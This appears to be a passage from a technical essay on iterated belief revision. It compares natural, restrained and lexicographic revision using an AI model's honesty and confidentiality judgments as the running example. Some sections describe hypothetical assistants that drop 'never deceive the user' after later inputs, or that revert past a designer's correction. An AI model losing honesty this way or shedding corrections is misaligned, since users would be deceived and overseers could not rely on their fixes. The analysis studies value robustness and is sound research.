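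The result looks even stranger because it depends on the order of events. Suppose the observer starts with no views, sees that the animal is red, and then forms the opinion that it is a bird. When the expert corrects her, natural revision takes her back to the moment before she formed that opinion, so she still believes that the animal is red. The observations and the correction are the same in both versions, and it is hard to see why their order should decide whether she keeps her belief about the colour.

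### Learning something only under current conditions

Liberatore (2023), in *Natural revision is contingently-conditionalized revision*, argues that the rule suits only one kind of information, not that it is mistaken in general. In his example, Bruno's cat escapes at a railway station, and Bruno searches the streets for it. He sees something move like a cat under a parked pickup and concludes that a cat is there. Then a station employee phones to say that his cat is safe in a room at the station. Bruno should now drop the belief that there is a cat under the pickup, since he took the shape for a cat only because he thought his own was loose nearby.

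In a second version, Bruno sees nothing under the pickup but hears meowing. After the phone call, he should still believe that he heard meowing, wherever his cat was.

In both versions, Bruno accepts x, then y, then not-x. A rule that receives only these three sentences must give the same answer in both versions, so it can't get both right. Natural revision drops y, which is correct in the shape version but wrong in the sound version. According to Liberatore, an agent using natural revision learns only that y holds under current conditions, which here means "if my cat is outside, then y".

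When the input contradicts what the agent believes, it cannot be true under the conditions that the agent takes to be actual. Liberatore shows that these "current conditions" then widen, level by level, until they include a world where the input is true. For the assistant accepting c, they cover the three worlds on levels 0 and 1 of the original ordering. In all three, h is correct, and c and d are not both correct. The assistant has therefore learned only that if honesty is correct, and confidentiality and directness are not both correct, then confidentiality is correct, which is narrower than "keep the operator's instructions confidential". This helps explain why natural revision disturbs h so little, since the assistant has accepted c only on the assumption that h holds.

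Liberatore's reading explains well when natural revision works, but it is a weaker argument for adopting the rule. He also describes a procedure, *uncontingent revision*, that takes the condition as part of the input. It handles both versions of the example correctly, given "if my cat is outside, there is a cat under the pickup" in one and "there was meowing, whatever the conditions" in the other. Natural revision supplies the condition automatically, so it cannot distinguish the two. However, uncontingent revision requires someone to decide, for each piece of information, which conditions it depends on.

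Only some moral judgments should lapse when a belief held at the time they were accepted turns out to be false. Suppose an assistant believes that the user is an adult and accepts that it may explain betting odds to them. If the user turns out to be a child, that permission should lapse, as it does under natural revision. But if the assistant accepts "never deceive the user" while it believes that the user is an adult, few people would want that judgment to lapse on the same discovery.

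### Founding judgments and later ones

How natural revision treats a moral judgment therefore depends heavily on when the agent acquired it. Let a be "the user is an adult", and suppose two assistants both believe h and a. The first has believed h since its initial ordering. The second initially rejected h, and its designers corrected it with a single update by h.

| Level | h in the founding ordering | h accepted later |
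|---|---|---|
| 0 (most plausible) | h, a | h, a |
| 1 | h, not-a | not-h, a |
| 2 | not-h, a | not-h, not-a |
| 3 (least plausible) | not-h, not-a | h, not-a |

The two assistants would give the same answers to questions about honesty. Then both learn that the user is a child. The first still believes h, but the second now believes not-h, as it would have if its designers had never corrected it. The correction had affected only the single world at the bottom, so the second assistant lost h when the user's age contradicted one of its current beliefs, even though the user's age gave it no reason to deceive.

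Someone who checked only what the second assistant believes would think the correction had worked. To find the weakness, they would have to ask what it would believe about honesty after various surprises, including surprises on other subjects. Repeating the correction while the assistant still believes h would not help, because natural revision changes nothing when the input is already believed.

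The same conservatism also protects bad founding judgments. The second assistant returned to its original view that deceiving users is acceptable because natural revision had kept that view almost intact beneath the correction. Designers have good reason to like this rule if they are confident in the founding ordering, but much less if they expect to find mistakes in it later. A later section discusses how the rule impairs the agent's ability to learn.

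Natural revision can make a late judgment as firm as a founding one if the judgment is taught separately for each situation. If the second assistant accepts "h, and the user is a child" and then "h, and the user is an adult", its ordering becomes identical to the first assistant's, because each update moves one more h-world to the bottom. But the assistant has to believe for a while that the user is a child, and the number of situations doubles with each additional basic sentence, so 20 sentences besides h produce more than a million situations. Lexicographic revision gives the second assistant the same ordering after a single update by h, because it moves all the h-worlds at once.

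## How does lexicographic revision rank new commitments against old ones?

Designers who correct an assistant with "never deceive the user" presumably want the correction to hold whoever the user turns out to be, and *lexicographic revision* has that effect. To revise by α, the agent places every world where α is true below every world where α is false, with lower again meaning more plausible, and keeps the old order within each group. Formally, if α is true in w and false in v, then w <′ v. Aravanis notes that this condition and the first two Darwiche–Pearl conditions, CR1 and CR2, together fix the entire new ordering.

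Abhaya Nayak introduced lexicographic revision in 1993 and developed it over the next decade, later with Pagnucco and Peppas. Spohn had already proposed the idea in *Ordinal Conditional Functions* (1988), the paper that introduced his ranks. It was his first proposal for how an ordering should change, and he rejected it almost immediately.

### What happens when the assistant accepts c

Here is the assistant's original ordering after lexicographic revision by c, the judgment that it should keep the operator's instructions confidential.

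| Level | Worlds after lexicographic revision by c |
|---|---|
| 0 (most plausible) | h, c, not-d |
| 1 | not-h, c, d |
| 2 | h, c, d; and not-h, c, not-d |
| 3 | h, not-c, not-d |
| 4 | h, not-c, d |
| 5 (least plausible) | not-h, not-c, d; and not-h, not-c, not-d |

Lexicographic revision changes the relative ranking of 12 of the 28 pairs of worlds, compared with two under natural revision. This is the most that the Darwiche–Pearl postulates allow, because they preserve the order among the c-worlds and among the not-c-worlds (12 pairs), and in four of the remaining 16 pairs the c-world was already ahead.

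The assistant's beliefs are the same as after natural revision by c, since "h, c, not-d" is again the single most plausible world. But the next most plausible world is now one in which honesty fails. If the assistant went on to accept d, it would lose h, as a later section shows.

The new judgment c, by contrast, survives every input that is logically consistent with it, which is 240 of the 255 possible inputs. Under natural revision it would survive 147. Honesty survived 225 in the original ordering, so a standard that the assistant has just accepted is better protected than honesty was at the start.

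This protection comes from a postulate called *Recalcitrance*:

If β does not entail ¬α, then α ∈ B(E ∗ α ∗ β).

Recalcitrance requires an agent that has just accepted α to keep it after any next input β that is logically consistent with α. Independence is weaker, since it protects α only if β alone would not have led the agent to reject α. Booth and Meyer point out that Recalcitrance, C1, C2 and the AGM postulates together characterise lexicographic revision.

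*Bounded Revision* (Rott 2007) gives an equivalent formula for revising by α and then by β. If α and β are consistent with each other, the agent ends up with the beliefs that "α and β" would have produced from the original state. Otherwise, it ends up with the beliefs that β alone would have produced. The original ordering therefore doesn't affect whether α survives, only what the agent believes alongside it. *Irrevocable revision* is stricter still. *Elementary Iterated Revision and the Levi Identity* (2019) mentions it as unusual because the agent retains earlier inputs whatever comes later.

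### The stack

Recalcitrance covers only the next input. *Can we forget how we learned?* (Liberatore, 2024) describes exactly how longer sequences order worlds. If two worlds differ on any input, the more plausible one is the world where the most recent such input is true. If they agree on every input, the founding ordering determines their ranking.

Newer inputs therefore take priority over older ones. To work out what the agent believes, we go through the inputs from newest to oldest, keeping each one that is consistent with everything already kept and skipping the rest. We then take the worlds in which all the kept inputs are true and select the most plausible of them by the founding ordering. The agent believes whatever is true in all of the selected worlds.

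A judgment is at its firmest immediately after the agent accepts it, and it sinks one place with every later input. Suppose an assistant accepts four inputs in this order:

1. h: never deceive the user
2. p: keep up the persona that the operator assigns
3. s: the persona is a human being
4. t: if p and s are both true, then h is not a correct standard (because users sometimes ask whether they are talking to a machine)

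| After input | Stack, newest first | Inputs kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | h | h |
| 2 | p, h | p, h |
| 3 | s, p, h | s, p, h |
| 4 | t, s, p, h | t, s, p |

After the first input, only an input that contradicts h could make the assistant drop h. After the second, an input that rules out "h and p" is enough, and after the third, one that rules out "h and p and s" is enough, as the fourth input does. None of the later inputs contradicts h by itself, and any three of the four are consistent with one another, so the assistant drops h only because it is the oldest. If the designers had taught h last, the assistant would have kept it and dropped whichever of the others came first.

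The defeated judgment remains in the stack. If the assistant then learns that the persona is not human, it skips s, keeps p, and can keep h again.

Liberatore also works out when the oldest input stops making any difference. With only two inputs, this happens when the older one is a tautology, a contradiction, or equivalent to the newer one or to its negation. With more, it happens when every consistent way of making the later inputs true or false determines whether the oldest is true. This condition is demanding, so an early moral judgment usually continues to break ties long after a combination of later inputs can override it.

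### The argument from recency

Booth and Meyer start from the Success postulate, which gives the latest input priority over everything the agent believed before, on the principle that the most recent information is best. They argue that it would be odd to favor an input when it arrives and then, once the next one arrives, treat it as no better than much older information. More recent information should therefore always be treated as better than older information, a requirement that natural revision badly violates.

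Nayak and colleagues supported the stronger principle with an example that Jin and Thielscher discuss. An agent believes that Tweety is a singing bird. If it learned that Tweety was not a bird, it would still believe that Tweety sings, and if it learned that Tweety did not sing, it would still believe that Tweety is a bird. It then learns that Tweety is not a bird and, later, that Tweety does not sing. Nayak and colleagues thought the only reasonable conclusion was that Tweety neither is a bird nor sings, as Recalcitrance requires. Jin and Thielscher reply that the description allows the agent to have been very sure that Tweety was a bird if it did not sing. An agent that was sure enough of this could reasonably go back to believing that Tweety is a bird.

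Success also supports the stronger principle less naturally than it seems to. Success applies once the agent has decided to accept an input. The agent may have accepted two inputs because both sources seemed reliable, but that does not make the second source more reliable than the first. The second report is not more up to date either, because AGM assumes, as Jin and Thielscher note, that inputs describe an unchanging world.

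### When the older belief deserves to win

Booth and Meyer's main counterexample takes place in a wildlife park. You see a creature that is clearly red but too far away to tell whether it is a bird or a land animal. A bystander who knows the area says that, since it is red, it is a bird, and you believe him. Then the creature comes closer and you can see that it is not a bird. Under lexicographic revision, you keep the two newest inputs, "it is not a bird" and the bystander's "if it is red, it is a bird", and conclude that it is not red, even though you clearly saw that it was.

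They then change the story. This time the creature only seems to be red, the person beside you is an expert on birds, and someone standing closer reports that it is not a bird. Now it is reasonable to conclude that the creature isn't red after all. Both versions contain the same sentences in the same order, so lexicographic revision gives the same answer in both. The answer should depend on how reliable each source is, which can't be determined from the order of arrival.

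Jin and Thielscher's counterexample concerns a moral belief. Throughout her childhood, Alice's parents taught her that a person who has told a lie is not a good person. After a first date with Bob, she believes that he is good. A reliable friend then tells her that Bob is a liar, and she accepts it. "Bob has told a lie" does not logically contradict "Bob is good", so Recalcitrance requires Alice to go on thinking him good and to give up what her parents taught her, at least as it applies to Bob. Jin and Thielscher claim only that it would be at least as reasonable for her to change her mind about Bob. That claim is enough for a counterexample, because Recalcitrance forbids her to do so however firmly she held the rule. People sometimes discover that such a rule is too strict by meeting a good person who has lied, but one date is weak evidence, and lexicographic revision would give the same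 result if Alice had merely heard that Bob was nice.

Spohn's reasons for rejecting the rule are more general, and all three bear on the assistant.

He objected that the order of inputs matters even when they don't conflict. Suppose the designers of an assistant with no prior views teach it h on Monday and c on Tuesday, and it later learns that the two cannot both be correct. It keeps c and drops h. If they had taught c first, it would have kept h, and if they had taught "h and c" as a single input, it would have been undecided. The designers may have chosen the order for convenience, but they have unintentionally ranked honesty below confidentiality.

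Changes are also irreversible. In the original ordering, "h, c, not-d" and "h, not-c, d" were tied, so an assistant that learned that exactly one of c and d was correct would not have known which. Suppose it accepts c by mistake and then accepts not-c. Its beliefs return to what they were, as C2 requires, but the tie is gone. If it then learned that exactly one of c and d was correct, it would choose d. *Iterated belief revision* confirms that no series of lexicographic revisions can make two worlds equally plausible once they differ in plausibility.

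Spohn's last objection was that the rule is too strong, because it moves even the least plausible α-world ahead of the most plausible world without α. He thought only the most certain information could justify this. After one instruction about confidentiality, the assistant ranks "h, c, d", which it had placed on the least plausible level, above "h, not-c, not-d", which is what it believed just before the instruction.

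### When is the latest moral judgment the best one?

For many factual questions, the latest report is a good guide because facts such as opening hours change. But "never deceive the user" doesn't become less credible just because the assistant accepted it long ago.

A deployed assistant can receive its inputs in the reverse order of their authority. Its designers' standards usually come first, in training, followed by the operator's instructions and then users' messages. If the assistant accepted all of these as inputs and ranked newer ones higher, users would outrank the operator, and the operator would outrank the designers. Anyone could then weaken a judgment the assistant learned earlier just by contradicting it.

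Recency is much better evidence when the later input is a considered correction. Suppose the designers find that the assistant has been misleading users, trace the problem to an older judgment, and teach the assistant h to replace it. In law, too, a later statute generally overrides an earlier one of the same rank because the legislature is entitled to change its mind, but an ordinary statute does not override an older constitution.

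Lexicographic revision works well when a correction is first made. The assistant from the last section that accepted h late would now keep it on learning that the user is a child. But every input the assistant accepts after the correction ranks above it, even a passing remark.

Spohn concluded that no single degree of firmness suits every input, and that each input should come with its own. Rott agrees that lexicographic revision accepts new information too firmly, and his *bounded revision* varies the firmness without numbers. Each input α comes with a second sentence δ that limits how many α-worlds move. The agent goes through the levels that contain α-worlds, starting with the most plausible, and moves the α-worlds on each level to the most plausible end of the ordering. It stops after the first level on which δ fails in some α-world. Only the best α-worlds move if δ is a contradiction,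 as in natural revision, and all of them move if δ is a tautology, as in lexicographic revision.

Someone still has to choose δ for each input, and the obvious choice may not give the intended protection. Suppose the assistant accepts c with h as the limit, hoping to protect honesty. The world "h, c, not-d" moves first. The next c-world is "not-h, c, d". Because h fails there, the assistant stops, but only after moving that world too. That world ends up just above "h, c, not-d", the same position it has after lexicographic revision.

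## Is restrained revision a better compromise?

Under natural revision, almost any surprising input can make an agent give up the previous one, whereas under lexicographic revision the agent gives it up only if the new input contradicts it. In *Restrained Revision*, Booth, Chopra and Meyer proposed an intermediate rule to replace natural revision, and Booth and Meyer developed it in their 2006 paper. The rule has two main postulates, Independence, which makes the agent keep an input somewhat longer than natural revision does, and (D), which stops the agent from keeping it as long as lexicographic revision does.

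### Independence

Independence requires the following:

If ¬α ∉ B(E ∗ β), then α ∈ B(E ∗ α ∗ β).

Under this postulate, an agent that accepts α and then β must still believe α if β alone would not have led it to reject α. Booth and Meyer drew the postulate from the red-bird example, in which the expert's news had no bearing on the animal's colour. Jin and Thielscher, who thought the Darwiche–Pearl postulates too permissive, proposed it independently in 2005 and named it.

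The matching condition on worlds is that if α is true in w and false in v, and w ≤ v, then w <′ v. An α-world that was level with a non-α-world must therefore move ahead of it. The two versions are equivalent. First, suppose Independence holds, and let β be true only in w and v. If w is at least as plausible as v, accepting β alone does not make the agent reject α. Independence then requires the agent to believe α after accepting α and then β, which happens only if w is now strictly more plausible than v. Conversely, suppose the condition on worlds holds. If accepting β alone does not make the agent reject α, then α is true in one of the most plausible β-worlds. Accepting α puts that world strictly ahead of every β-world where α is false, so the agent still believes α after then accepting β.

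Independence has the condition of C4 and the conclusion of C3, and it implies both. C3 and C4 together do not imply Independence, because natural revision satisfies them but violates it. Suppose the assistant accepts c (keep the operator's instructions confidential) and then learns that neither honesty nor directness is a correct standard. Without first accepting c, the assistant would have been undecided about c after this news, because the two worlds that fit the news were tied. Natural revision leaves them tied even after the assistant accepts c, so the assistant gives up c when the news arrives. Independence requires it to keep c.

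*A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (2026) gives another example, in which the inputs concern agents' beliefs. One operator satisfies the counterparts of C3 and C4, but surprising information about one agent's beliefs can make it discard information it has just received about another's.

Booth and Meyer call a revision operator *admissible* if it satisfies C1, C2, Independence and the AGM postulates for epistemic states, including the requirement that equivalent inputs produce the same ordering. Lexicographic revision and Darwiche and Pearl's operator are admissible, but natural revision is not. C1 to C4 allowed 18 orderings after the assistant accepts c, and admissibility leaves 13 of them.

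Booth and Chandler (2018), in *On Strengthening the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, describe Independence as popular and praise it as more modest than principles that identify an epistemic state with an ordering. But in Liberatore's example of the escaped cat, Independence wrongly requires Bruno to go on believing that there is a cat under the pickup, because the phone call alone would not have ruled it out. The permission to explain betting odds to an adult could likewise remain in force after the user is found to be a child.

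### When two inputs exclude each other

Two inputs *counteract* in a given state if each, taken alone, would lead the agent to reject the other. Contradictory inputs always counteract, but consistent ones can too. In the assistant's original state, c and d (answer every question directly) are consistent but counteract.

The postulate (D) settles what happens when such inputs arrive one after the other:

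If α and β counteract in E, then ¬α ∈ B(E ∗ α ∗ β).

When two inputs counteract, the agent must reject the earlier one. In terms of worlds, when the agent accepts α, only the best α-worlds may catch up with or overtake non-α-worlds that were more plausible. This gives the right answer in the wildlife-park example, where lexicographic revision failed. The bystander's claim that the creature must be a bird if it is red counteracts with the later observation that it is not a bird, so the observer drops the claim and still believes that the creature is red.

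### The rule and what it does to honesty

An agent who revises by α under *restrained revision* makes the most plausible α-worlds the most plausible worlds overall. The other worlds keep their order, except that α-worlds become more plausible than any non-α-worlds they were tied with.

Booth and Meyer prove that this is the only admissible operator that satisfies (D). Take any two worlds that are not among the best α-worlds. If α is true in both or false in both, C1 and C2 preserve their order. If α is true in only one, Independence puts that world strictly ahead if it was level or ahead before, and (D) keeps it behind if it was behind. These are all the cases, so only one ordering is possible.

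Here is the assistant's original ordering after restrained revision by c.

| Level | Worlds after restrained revision by c |
|---|---|
| 0 (most plausible) | h, c, not-d |
| 1 | h, not-c, not-d |
| 2 | h, not-c, d |
| 3 | not-h, c, d |
| 4 | h, c, d; and not-h, c, not-d |
| 5 (least plausible) | not-h, not-c, d; and not-h, not-c, not-d |

The only difference from natural revision is that the four worlds at the top split into two levels. Restrained revision changes the relative ranking of six pairs of worlds, compared with two under natural revision and 12 under lexicographic revision. No admissible operator could change fewer than six here, and Booth and Meyer show that, in general, restrained revision is the most conservative admissible operator.

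Under restrained revision, the new judgment c survives 156 of the 255 possible inputs, much closer to the 147 under natural revision than to the 240 under lexicographic revision.

The honesty judgment h survives 228 inputs, three more than before. One of the added inputs is "either all three standards are correct or none is", which used to leave the assistant undecided about h. The assistant now prefers worlds where c is true, so it concludes that all three standards are correct. The next section proves that, under restrained revision, updates that h survives can never shrink h's protection set.

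If the assistant re-asserts h in its original state, the world with all three standards moves below the three worlds that were tied with it, and h then survives 232 inputs. A second re-assertion immediately afterwards changes nothing, because no h-world is still tied with a world where h is false.

### Backward revision

Restrained revision can also be carried out in two steps. The first is *backward revision*, which Odile Papini studied in 2001 and which gives the new input the lowest priority. The agent keeps every strict ranking in its old ordering and uses the input only to break ties, so it may not believe the input afterwards. The second step is natural revision by the same input.

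Backward revision by c puts "h, c, not-d" ahead of "h, not-c, d", which had been tied with it, and splits the top level as the table shows. The assistant still believes not-c at this point. Natural revision then moves "h, c, not-d" to the bottom, which completes the ordering above.

Booth and Meyer quote Rott's complaint that natural revision treats the last input but one "with utter disrespect". The backward step addresses this by letting each input affect the whole ordering, so that some of its effect remains if a later, surprising input rules out the worlds the agent considered most plausible.

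### The three rules after two inputs

All three rules have the same form when an agent accepts α and then β. If a certain condition holds, the agent ends up with the beliefs that accepting "α and β" in the original state would have produced. Otherwise, it ends up with the beliefs that accepting β alone would have produced. The condition differs for each rule, and *Elementary Belief Revision Operators* (Chandler and Booth, 2022) sets out all three side by side.

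| Rule | When the agent believes what "α and β" would have produced |
|---|---|
| Natural | β is consistent with what it believes after α |
| Restrained | α and β do not counteract |
| Lexicographic | α and β are logically consistent |

So under restrained and lexicographic revision, an agent that accepts α and then β always ends up either believing α or rejecting it. This is not obviously an advantage, because an agent should sometimes suspend judgment when the evidence for and against a moral judgment is balanced. Darwiche and Pearl's own operator allows this.

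### The murder case

Darwiche and Pearl considered (D) in 1997 and rejected it because of this example. You believe that exactly one of two people, John and Mary, committed a murder. You then get persuasive evidence that John did it, and later persuasive evidence that Mary did. The two inputs counteract, so (D) requires you to conclude that Mary is guilty and John is not. Darwiche and Pearl thought you should conclude that both are guilty.

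Booth and Meyer reply that this argument assumes newer information should take precedence over older information. In the wildlife park case, it should not. The two cases have the same structure, since in both the original belief is consistent with each input separately but not with both together. (D) preserves the original belief in both cases.

The reply shows that (D) is sometimes right, but a postulate is meant to hold always. In *When is an example a counterexample?*, Pacuit, Pedersen and Romeijn (2013) examine an alleged counterexample to another principle of iterated revision and conclude that it applies the theory in too little detail. The murder case is open to the same criticism, because the sentences "John did it" and "Mary did it" leave out what kind of evidence supports them. If the evidence is John's fingerprints on the weapon and then Mary's, the second set doesn't explain away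 the first, and you should probably stop believing there was only one murderer. If it is two witnesses who each saw a single attacker, the second witness casts doubt on the first.

### Two moral updates that clash

The assistant faces a similar choice if it accepts c and then d. The two standards are logically consistent, but the assistant finds them implausible together. If it follows (D), it gives up c and keeps h. If it reasons as Darwiche and Pearl do about the murder, it accepts both standards and gives up h, because h is false in the most plausible world where both standards hold. Of the 13 orderings that an admissible operator could produce after c, only the restrained one lets the assistant keep h when it then accepts d. One other leaves it undecided about h, and the remaining 11 make it believe not-h.

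(D) seems the better guide if the two updates are separate instructions. An operator that asks for confidentiality in March and directness in June may not have noticed that they conflict, and it has not said that honesty should give way. As with the two witnesses, neither instruction supports the combination. If the operator knows about the conflict and still insists on both standards, it has in effect asserted "c and d" as a single input, so every AGM agent with this ordering loses h.

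Even for separate instructions, giving up c completely is crude. Most people would look for an exception, such as answering every question directly unless it is about the operator's instructions. The assistant's three basic sentences cannot express that exception, so none of the rules can produce it.

(D) favours whatever the agent's ordering supported before the two inputs arrived, which need not be honesty. Suppose a different assistant starts with no commitment to honesty and thinks that honesty and keeping up a persona are unlikely to both be correct standards. Its designers teach it h, and an operator then tells it to keep up a persona. If the two inputs counteract, (D) requires it to drop h.

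### Where restrained revision goes wrong

A late correction can also fail because, as Booth and Meyer prove, restrained revision can let an older input prevail over a newer one that contradicted it. Suppose an assistant believes that the user is an adult and has no view on honesty (h). A bad instruction leads it to accept not-h, and its designers correct this with h. When it then learns that the user is a child, it goes back to believing not-h. The bad instruction had already broken the tie between h and not-h in favor of not-h in the worlds where the user is a child. The correction moved only the best h-world, in which the user is an adult, and had no ties left to break. Natural revision would have left the assistant undecided about h, and lexicographic revision would have kept the correction.

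Booth and Meyer add two examples of their own against the rule. Both depend on a property they prove for restrained revision. If an agent's initial beliefs are consistent with each input taken separately, the agent keeps all of those beliefs through the whole series of inputs.

In one example, a teacher believes that a boy in her class has won a mathematics competition that can have only one winner. She interviews the boys in turn, and each tells her that either he won or one of the girls did. The sensible conclusion is that a girl won, and lexicographic revision gives this result. Under restrained revision, the teacher still believes that a boy won and concludes that it was the last one she interviewed.

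In the other case, an agent believes p and then hears from many sources, who each say "if p, then q" and then "not q". Every source has in effect denied p, but no single statement contradicts p, so the agent keeps believing it however many sources there are. Keeping p is more reasonable if the statements all come from one source. If p is a protected moral judgment, this resistance helps against manipulative sources, but it also keeps the agent from correcting a mistaken judgment when the sources are right.

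Booth and Meyer recommend the class of admissible operators and do not claim that restrained revision is the best rule. They think an agent should change operators according to the context, the strength of its beliefs and its sources. An ordering does not contain enough information to make that choice, so they propose adding more structure to epistemic states. But the agent then needs a rule for revising the added structure, which raises the same problem. They conjecture that after enough additions the process will end in a unique answer.

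### What the three rules have in common

Researchers keep returning to natural, restrained and lexicographic revision even though the Darwiche–Pearl postulates allow many other rules. Chandler and Booth found a principle that separates these three from all the others. They call it *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, after a condition in voting theory that a group's ranking of two candidates may not depend on how its members rank a third. For revision, it means the new ranking of two worlds depends only on their old ranking and on whether the input is true in each. The principle exempts pairs that include one of the best worlds in which the input is true, because Success already determines where those worlds go.

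Among revision rules that satisfy AGM and C1 to C4, only these three satisfy the principle. *Elementary Iterated Revision and the Levi Identity* presented an earlier version of this result in 2019, but it used stronger assumptions and its proof contained a mistake, which the later paper corrects.

At the central step of the proof, the postulates leave open whether an α-world tied with a non-α-world stays level or moves ahead, and whether an α-world that is behind stays behind, draws level or moves ahead. That gives six combinations, of which three are impossible. For example, suppose every α-world that was behind drew level. Two α-worlds that were both behind the same non-α-world would then be level with it, and so with each other, even if one had been more plausible. C1 forbids this. The three remaining combinations are natural, restrained and lexicographic revision.

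Darwiche and Pearl's own operator violates the principle. When the assistant accepts c, "not-h, c, d" overtakes "h, not-c, d" but only draws level with "h, not-c, not-d", although it was behind both. The operator takes account of how far behind it was. This seems reasonable, since a world that was slightly less plausible than another should need less evidence to overtake it. The principle rules out using these distances, so anyone who thinks they matter has reason to reject all three rules.

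The principle also implies that an epistemic state is just an ordering of worlds. Chandler and Booth reject that view and suggest looking for a weaker version of the principle that doesn't imply it.

The result also gives no reason to prefer restrained revision to the other two rules. If anything, a stricter form of the principle, without the exception for the best worlds, favours lexicographic revision. Chandler and Booth show that lexicographic revision is the only one of the three rules that satisfies this stricter form. They derive this from Kenneth Arrow's theorem that, under a few mild conditions, a voting method must make one voter a dictator. Here the two "voters" are the old ordering and the new input, and Success requires the dictator to be the input.

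## Can updates that are each harmless add up to overturn a protected judgment?

Updates that are each harmless can add up to overturn a protected judgment under lexicographic revision, but not under natural or restrained revision. An update can leave a judgment in place but reorder worlds that the agent does not currently believe in. Later updates that the judgment would once have survived may then overturn it. This is *erosion*, in which a judgment's protection set loses updates because of updates that did not themselves overturn the judgment.

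Erosion is easy to miss because, after the assistant accepts c (keep the operator's instructions confidential), it holds the same beliefs under all three rules, including h (never deceive the user). Someone would have to ask what it would believe after a further update to find a difference.

### The proof for two updates

Let α and β be consistent sentences. The claim is that natural and restrained revision both satisfy this condition:

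If h ∈ B(E ∗ α) and h ∈ B(E ∗ β), then h ∈ B(E ∗ α ∗ β).

If h would survive α alone and β alone, then it survives α followed by β. Since β can be any update in h's protection set, accepting α removes nothing from that set.

For natural revision there are two cases, which Boutilier uses to analyse every pair of natural revisions.

1. Suppose β is consistent with what the agent believes after α. By Preservation, the agent then gives up nothing when it accepts β. It believed h after α, so it still does.
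2. Suppose β contradicts what the agent believes after α. By CB, the agent ends up with the beliefs that β alone would have produced, and h is one of them.

The proof for restrained revision starts from a formula that Booth and Meyer prove no other AGM rule satisfies. It too has two cases.

1. Suppose α and β counteract, so that each alone would lead the agent to reject the other. The agent then ends up with the beliefs that β alone would have produced, which include h.
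2. Suppose they do not counteract. The agent then ends up with the beliefs that "α and β" would have produced from the original state. At least one of the two updates, taken alone, leaves the other possible. If that one is α, Conjunction 1 and Conjunction 2 together imply that revising by "α and β" gives the same beliefs as revising by α and then simply adding β. Adding β removes nothing, so h stays. If it is β, the same argument works with α and β exchanged.

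When the assistant accepts c and then d (answer every question directly), case 2 applies under natural revision and case 1 under restrained revision. Either way, the assistant ends up believing h, not-c and d, just as it would have if it had accepted d alone.

### What happens to entrenchment

The judgment h survives an input when some h-world that fits the input is more plausible than every not-h-world that fits it. The protection set therefore keeps all its members exactly when every h-world stays more plausible than all the not-h-worlds it previously outranked. If one such pair ties or changes places, h loses its protection against the input that is true only in those two worlds.

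It follows that any judgment less entrenched than h stays less entrenched after a harmless update. If g is less entrenched than h, then some world where g is false is more plausible than every world where h is false. Since h must be true in that world, the world remains more plausible than every world where h is false after a harmless update, so g is still less entrenched than h.

This applies even to the judgment the agent has just accepted. Under natural and restrained revision by c, the most plausible not-c-world is on level 1 and the most plausible not-h-world is on level 3, so the assistant would give up confidentiality more readily than honesty. Under lexicographic revision, these two worlds swap levels.

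The result does not cover ties. If g and h are equally entrenched, restrained revision, unlike natural revision, can make g more entrenched than h, because it breaks ties in favour of the input.

### Series of any length

Suppose the assistant receives a long series of updates, each of which h would have survived at the start. The first update removes nothing from the protection set, so the set still contains the second. The assistant therefore keeps h after the second update, which also removes nothing from the set. By induction, the assistant never gives up h, and at the end h still survives every input it would have survived at the start.

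Each update only has to be harmless when it arrives, not at the start. This condition is slightly weaker because the protection set can grow, as it does under restrained revision by c. The guarantee ends with the first update that overturns h, and the next section covers what happens then.

Under natural or restrained revision, if h survives each of a thousand updates when each is applied to the original state, it survives all of them in any order and with any number of repetitions, as long as they arrive separately. This makes testing much simpler than it would be under the Darwiche–Pearl postulates alone, which do not guarantee the result.

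Boutilier proved a related result for natural revision. After accepting any series of inputs, an agent has the same beliefs as if it had revised its original state once, by a conjunction of one or more of those inputs. Boutilier wrote in a later paper that iterated revision can be "virtual", since tests of single revisions are enough to work out the result. For c followed by d, the conjunction contains only d, because the assistant rejects d when it believes c and h.

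In the competition example, the underlying property is that inputs that are each consistent with the initial beliefs never remove any of them. Booth and Meyer prove this special case for restrained revision. The argument above also establishes it, for natural revision too, because by Preservation every initial belief survives every such input. But the special case doesn't cover c and d, since the assistant starts out rejecting both, or the many updates that correct an agent about one subject without changing its view of honesty.

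### How lexicographic revision loses h

Lexicographic revision by c moves "not-h, c, d" ahead of the previously more plausible "h, not-c, d". The assistant still believes h, because the most plausible world is "h, c, not-d". But accepting d rules out that world, and the most plausible world left is "not-h, c, d", where honesty fails.

| Rule | Inputs that h survives after c (225 before) | Most plausible world after c, then d | Most plausible world after "c and d" as one update |
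|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 225 | h, not-c, d | not-h, c, d |
| Restrained | 228 | h, not-c, d | not-h, c, d |
| Lexicographic | 156 | not-h, c, d | not-h, c, d |

At the start, h survives 225 inputs. Lexicographic revision by c removes 72 of these and adds three others. Exchanging c and d makes no difference because they play symmetrical roles in the ordering. The assistant loses h after both updates, in either order, although h would have survived either update alone.

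An update can leave a judgment in place but allow a later update to overturn it, whether or not the judgment is moral. *Elementary Iterated Revision and the Levi Identity* illustrates lexicographic revision with four worlds, ordered from most to least plausible as w, then y, then x and z tied. The input is true only in y and z, so the new order is y, z, w, x. Consider a judgment that is false only in z. The agent believes it before the revision, when w is the most plausible world, and still believes it afterwards, when y is. But if the agent then learns that either w or z is actual, it concludes that the judgment is false, because z is now more plausible than w. Before the revision, it would have concluded that the judgment was true.

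Under lexicographic revision, a series of jointly consistent updates has the same effect on beliefs as a single update by their conjunction. Designers who use this rule therefore have to test the protected judgment h against combinations of updates, and even 20 updates have more than a million possible combinations.

Erosion under lexicographic revision can also be good reasoning. In the bird-expert version of Booth and Meyer's wildlife-park story, the observer reasons well when she concludes that the creature isn't red, although neither the expert's remark nor the later report alone would have changed her mind. Most arguments that change someone's mind likewise combine several premises that are each compatible with the old view.

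### Which other rules avoid erosion?

Natural and restrained revision both satisfy (D), which explains the result. Under (D), the agent rejects the earlier of two counteracting inputs, and only the best α-worlds can catch up with more plausible non-α-worlds.

If a rule satisfies the AGM postulates, C1 to C4, and (D), and h survives α, then h does not erode, because every h-world that is ahead of a not-h-world stays ahead. If α is true in both worlds or false in both, C1 and C2 preserve their order. If α is true only in the h-world, C3 preserves its lead. If α is true only in the not-h-world, (D) lets that world catch up only if it is one of the best α-worlds, which it can't be because h is true in all of those.

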